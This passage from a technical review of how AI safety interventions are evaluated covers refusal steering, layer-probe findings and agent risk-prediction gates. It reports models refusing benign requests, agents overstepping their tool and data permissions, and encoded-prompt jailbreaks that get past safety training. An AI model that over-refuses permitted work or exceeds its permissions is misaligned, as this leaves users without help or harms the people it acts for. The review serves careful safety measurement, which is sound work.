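In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, the gate's accuracy limited the results more than the choice of intervention did. On the difficult benign prompts, canned refusals added 15.0 percentage points to the model's own refusal rate and steering added 13.8. Steering therefore caused refusals on about 92% of the falsely flagged prompts that the model would otherwise have answered. Gentler steering might have let the model answer more of them, but it would probably have stopped fewer harmful replies as well. A more accurate gate could both reduce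 mistaken refusals and stop more harmful replies.

### Models that register danger and answer anyway

A model can give a harmful answer even when a probe on its activations detects that the prompt is harmful. Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, found this while studying models that skip some layers to save computation. They trained a linear probe on each layer to separate harmful from harmless prompts. The probe at layer 16 of 32 had an AUROC of 0.946. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 got a harmful answer even though the layer 20 probe classified them as harmful.

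The probe detected all 62 of these cases, so a gate using it would have flagged them, and a canned refusal would have stopped them. But they show that a tester can't infer from a danger signal inside the model that the model will refuse. A tester also can't calculate the gate's recall on answered requests from these 62 cases alone, because that requires the number of harmful answers on the safe side of the boundary as well.

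Li and Harris then changed one later layer at a time to test whether it affected the outcome. In one case, the model refused to write a fake news report about a government disaster when it ran layer 21, but wrote the report when it skipped that layer. The probe at layer 16 had marked the prompt as clearly dangerous, and skipping a later layer could not change that reading. The experiment shows that later layers can decide the outcome, but such reversals were rare. Among cases where two automated judges agreed, skipping a layer turned six refusals into harmful answers and left 170 unchanged. Running a skipped layer turned one harmful answer into a refusal.

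They also copied the activations at the end of a harmful prompt into the model while it processed a benign one. The harmful prompt asked for a tutorial on exploiting security flaws, and the benign one asked how developers could find and repair them. The model began by saying it couldn't provide tutorials, then outlined how to do the repairs. In this single example, the model used the wording of a refusal but still gave help, a distinction that a refusal rate doesn't capture.

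The same paper shows why interventions that affect more than refusal need to be tested on safe prompts too. Running every skipped layer while the model processed the prompt cut harmful replies on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, from 41.7% to 9.6%, but raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 12.0% to 27.6%. Running the layers during both prompt processing and writing cut harmful replies to 7.6% and refusals of safe prompts to 7.2%. The two versions produce harmful replies at similar rates, but the first refuses almost four times as many safe prompts.

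### Warnings that change an agent's actions without making them safer

An agent can respond to a flag in more ways than a chatbot can. Zhao and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model that predicts whether an agent's next action will break a safety rule. In the optional version, the agent may request a prediction and decide whether and how to use it. The gated version, described earlier, sends risky actions back for revision.

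The table shows the results on HarnessAudit, a benchmark of office-style digital tasks. The safety score starts at 100 and falls when the agent oversteps its permissions for tools, resources or information. Completion measures how much of the task the agent finished, also out of 100.

| Agent model | Safety: no prediction | Optional | Gated | Completion: no prediction | Optional | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
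| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

The gate raised the safety score of all four agents, but two of them finished noticeably less work. Optional predictions lowered the score for two agents and raised it by less than three points for the other two.

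The agents requested an optional prediction in 25% to 47% of tasks, and their next action then differed from the original plan in 88% to 95% of cases. But the recorded share of corrections from unsafe to safe was only 0% to 20%. Counting how often an agent changes its plan would therefore greatly overstate the benefit of a warning. In three traces, the agent received a forecast of zero risk and then took the action it had already prepared.

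Part of the problem is that the predictions miss risks. Zhao and colleagues found that a model could have high accuracy and still miss many risky actions, and that this got worse when the model had to predict further ahead. For several models, recall fell sharply for predictions beyond the current action, while accuracy stayed fairly stable. An agent that relies on a false "no risk" forecast may be less careful than one that received no forecast.

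To find out whether the content of the predictions mattered, the researchers altered what the gate returned to the Qwen agent.

| Feedback | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Same verdict, with unrelated text instead of the explanation and advice | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted prediction | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of trying the action in a separate copy of the environment | 84.7 | 78.3 |

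With inverted predictions, the gate let through actions it classified as risky and sent back those it classified as safe. This produced the best safety score in the table because the agent did very little and so had few chances to break rules. Anyone who compared only safety scores would have chosen this gate, even though its predictions had been deliberately inverted.

When Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanation with unrelated text, they also removed the risk score, the policy information and the suggested actions, but they kept the verdict on whether the action was risky. The gate could therefore still block the right actions, so their conclusion that safety gains need not come from valid predictions should be read more cautiously. Task completion fell by more than ten points without the replaced and removed details, which suggests that they helped the agent finish its task.

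Trying each action in a separate copy of the environment gave the gate direct evidence of what the action would do, but the safety score was no higher than with ordinary predictions. Checking one action at a time can miss cases where the agent breaks a rule through a later step.

The gated version also used 6.3 times as many tokens per task as the unguarded agent on HarnessAudit. On IS-Bench, which covers household tasks, it used 3.2 times as many, with mixed safety results. For GPT-5.6-Terra, the share of all runs with confirmed safe success fell from 27.5% to 26.0% with the gate. Among only the runs that the benchmark could settle, safe success rose from 29.4% to 31.6%. The published rates imply that the share of runs it could settle fell from about 93% to 82%, so the apparent improvement came from a smaller denominator.

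### Why the test needs benign requests

A system that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, just as a classifier that flags everything misses no harmful content. Neither failure shows up in a test with only harmful requests.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem using encoded prompts, in which an attacker disguises the text to get past a model's safety training. Researchers usually test these attacks by sending encoded harmful requests and counting refusals. Zhang, Xu and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones on matching themes, each in plain and encoded form.

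| Model | Harmful refused, plain | Benign refused, plain | Harmful refused, encoded | Benign refused, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Llama refused encoded benign requests as often as encoded harmful ones, so its refusals no longer depended on harm. Refusal rates on the encoded harmful requests alone don't show this, because by that measure all four models look safe and nearly alike, and Llama looks best. Zhang and colleagues call the difference between the refusal rates on harmful and benign requests the harm gap, which is Youden's J calculated from refusals instead of flags. Llama's harm gap fell from 0.82 on plain text to zero on encoded text, while Qwen's fell only from 0.81 to 0.61.

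The researchers argue that a test with only harmful requests gives almost the same score to a model that refuses based on content and one that refuses based on format. They take no position on whether refusing disguised text is a reasonable policy, though it may be, since few ordinary users send it. The size of the effect depends on the encoding. With a different one, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of benign ones.

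Besides the encoded text, the attack message has a template that announces the encoding and asks the model to work with it. To test the template's effect separately, Zhang and colleagues put plain requests into it. Llama's refusal rate on benign requests rose from 10% to 83%, while Qwen's barely changed. Someone testing a gate or a steering method can also put plain, harmless requests into the template to check whether the template itself triggers refusals.

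Testing only harmful requests can also hide progress. Tülu 3's developers published the model at several stages of training. From the first stage to the last, its refusal rate fell from 99% to 94% on encoded harmful requests, which could be chance, and from 79% to 48% on encoded benign ones. A test of harmful requests alone would have shown no improvement, or a slight decline.

Sometimes one model resists more attacks while another refuses fewer safe prompts, and the better choice depends on how many attackers the operator expects. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used several methods to train Gemma-2-9B to refuse harmful requests. Training on preferred and rejected replies gave an attack success rate of 0.0% on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests in plain and disguised forms, but the model refused 31.6% of the safe XSTest prompts. Training on written safety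 reasoning gave an attack success rate of 7.9%, and the model refused only 0.8% of the safe prompts. The difference in attack success was larger on the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak, which succeeded 3.4% of the time against the first model and 38.6% against the second.

A test can also include requests that need a full, working answer, because a damaged model may write nonsense that is neither a refusal nor harmful. In Li and Harris's tests on WildJailbreak, the layer-skipping model DiffSkip gave fewer harmful replies than FlexiDepth, another layer-skipping model (31% against 42%). But 92% of DiffSkip's replies got stuck in repetition, compared with 4% of FlexiDepth's.

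### Errors of the judge that scores the outcome

Researchers usually use another safety classifier to judge whether each reply is harmful, so its mistakes affect the measured attack success rate. If an operator uses one classifier both to block replies and to score those that remain, the measured rate will be zero, however many harmful replies the classifier missed, because it has already blocked every reply it would label harmful.

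A different classifier avoids this extreme case but may have some of the same blind spots. Li and Harris used WildGuard to score both harmful replies and false refusals, and Nguyen and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to score harmful replies. In *TRACE*, WildGuard's F1 on responses was only about 70%, so a difference of a few points between two systems may be due to the judge's errors as much as to the systems themselves.

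If the judge's error rates are known and stay the same, the Rogan–Gladen correction can remove their average effect. But an intervention can change those rates by removing the replies that are easiest to recognize. For example, if the judge recognizes 95% of blunt harmful replies and 40% of subtle ones, an intervention that removes a larger share of the blunt replies lowers the percentage of the remaining harmful replies that the judge recognizes.

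| | Blunt harmful replies | Subtle harmful replies | Real total | Counted by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 40 | 20 | 60 | 46 |
| After the intervention | 4 | 18 | 22 | 11 |

The real number falls by 63%, but the judge's count falls by 76%. The judge's overall recall dropped from 77% to 50% because the remaining replies were mostly subtle. Correcting the second row with the 77% recall would therefore still give too low a figure.

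Other judges measure the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues used a judge that marked each reply as a successful jailbreak or not. It reported jailbreaks in 61% to 70% of replies to plain benign prompts, which contained no attack. On harmful prompts, the jailbreak rate it reported was within a percentage point of the share of replies that weren't refusals. It was detecting the absence of a refusal, so any off-topic or useless answer to a harmful request would count as a successful attack. Another of their judges made the opposite mistake and counted replies as refusals when they only repeated the encoded text. Six of the 12 faults they found in their own measurements made the models look safer than they were.

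Nguyen and colleagues measured over-refusal with a list of refusal phrases, which can miss evasive replies. Such a list can also count a reply as a refusal even though it goes on to help, like the reply in Li and Harris's security example. When different methods score harmful replies and refusals, an intervention that changes the style of the replies can shift the two rates by different amounts.

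People therefore need to label a sample of replies from each condition, including those written after the intervention. The labels work best if the annotators don't know which system produced a reply, and if they record separately whether it is a refusal and whether it contains usable harmful help. In the invented example, labelling only the replies from before the intervention would have put the judge's recall at 77% and missed its fall to 50%.
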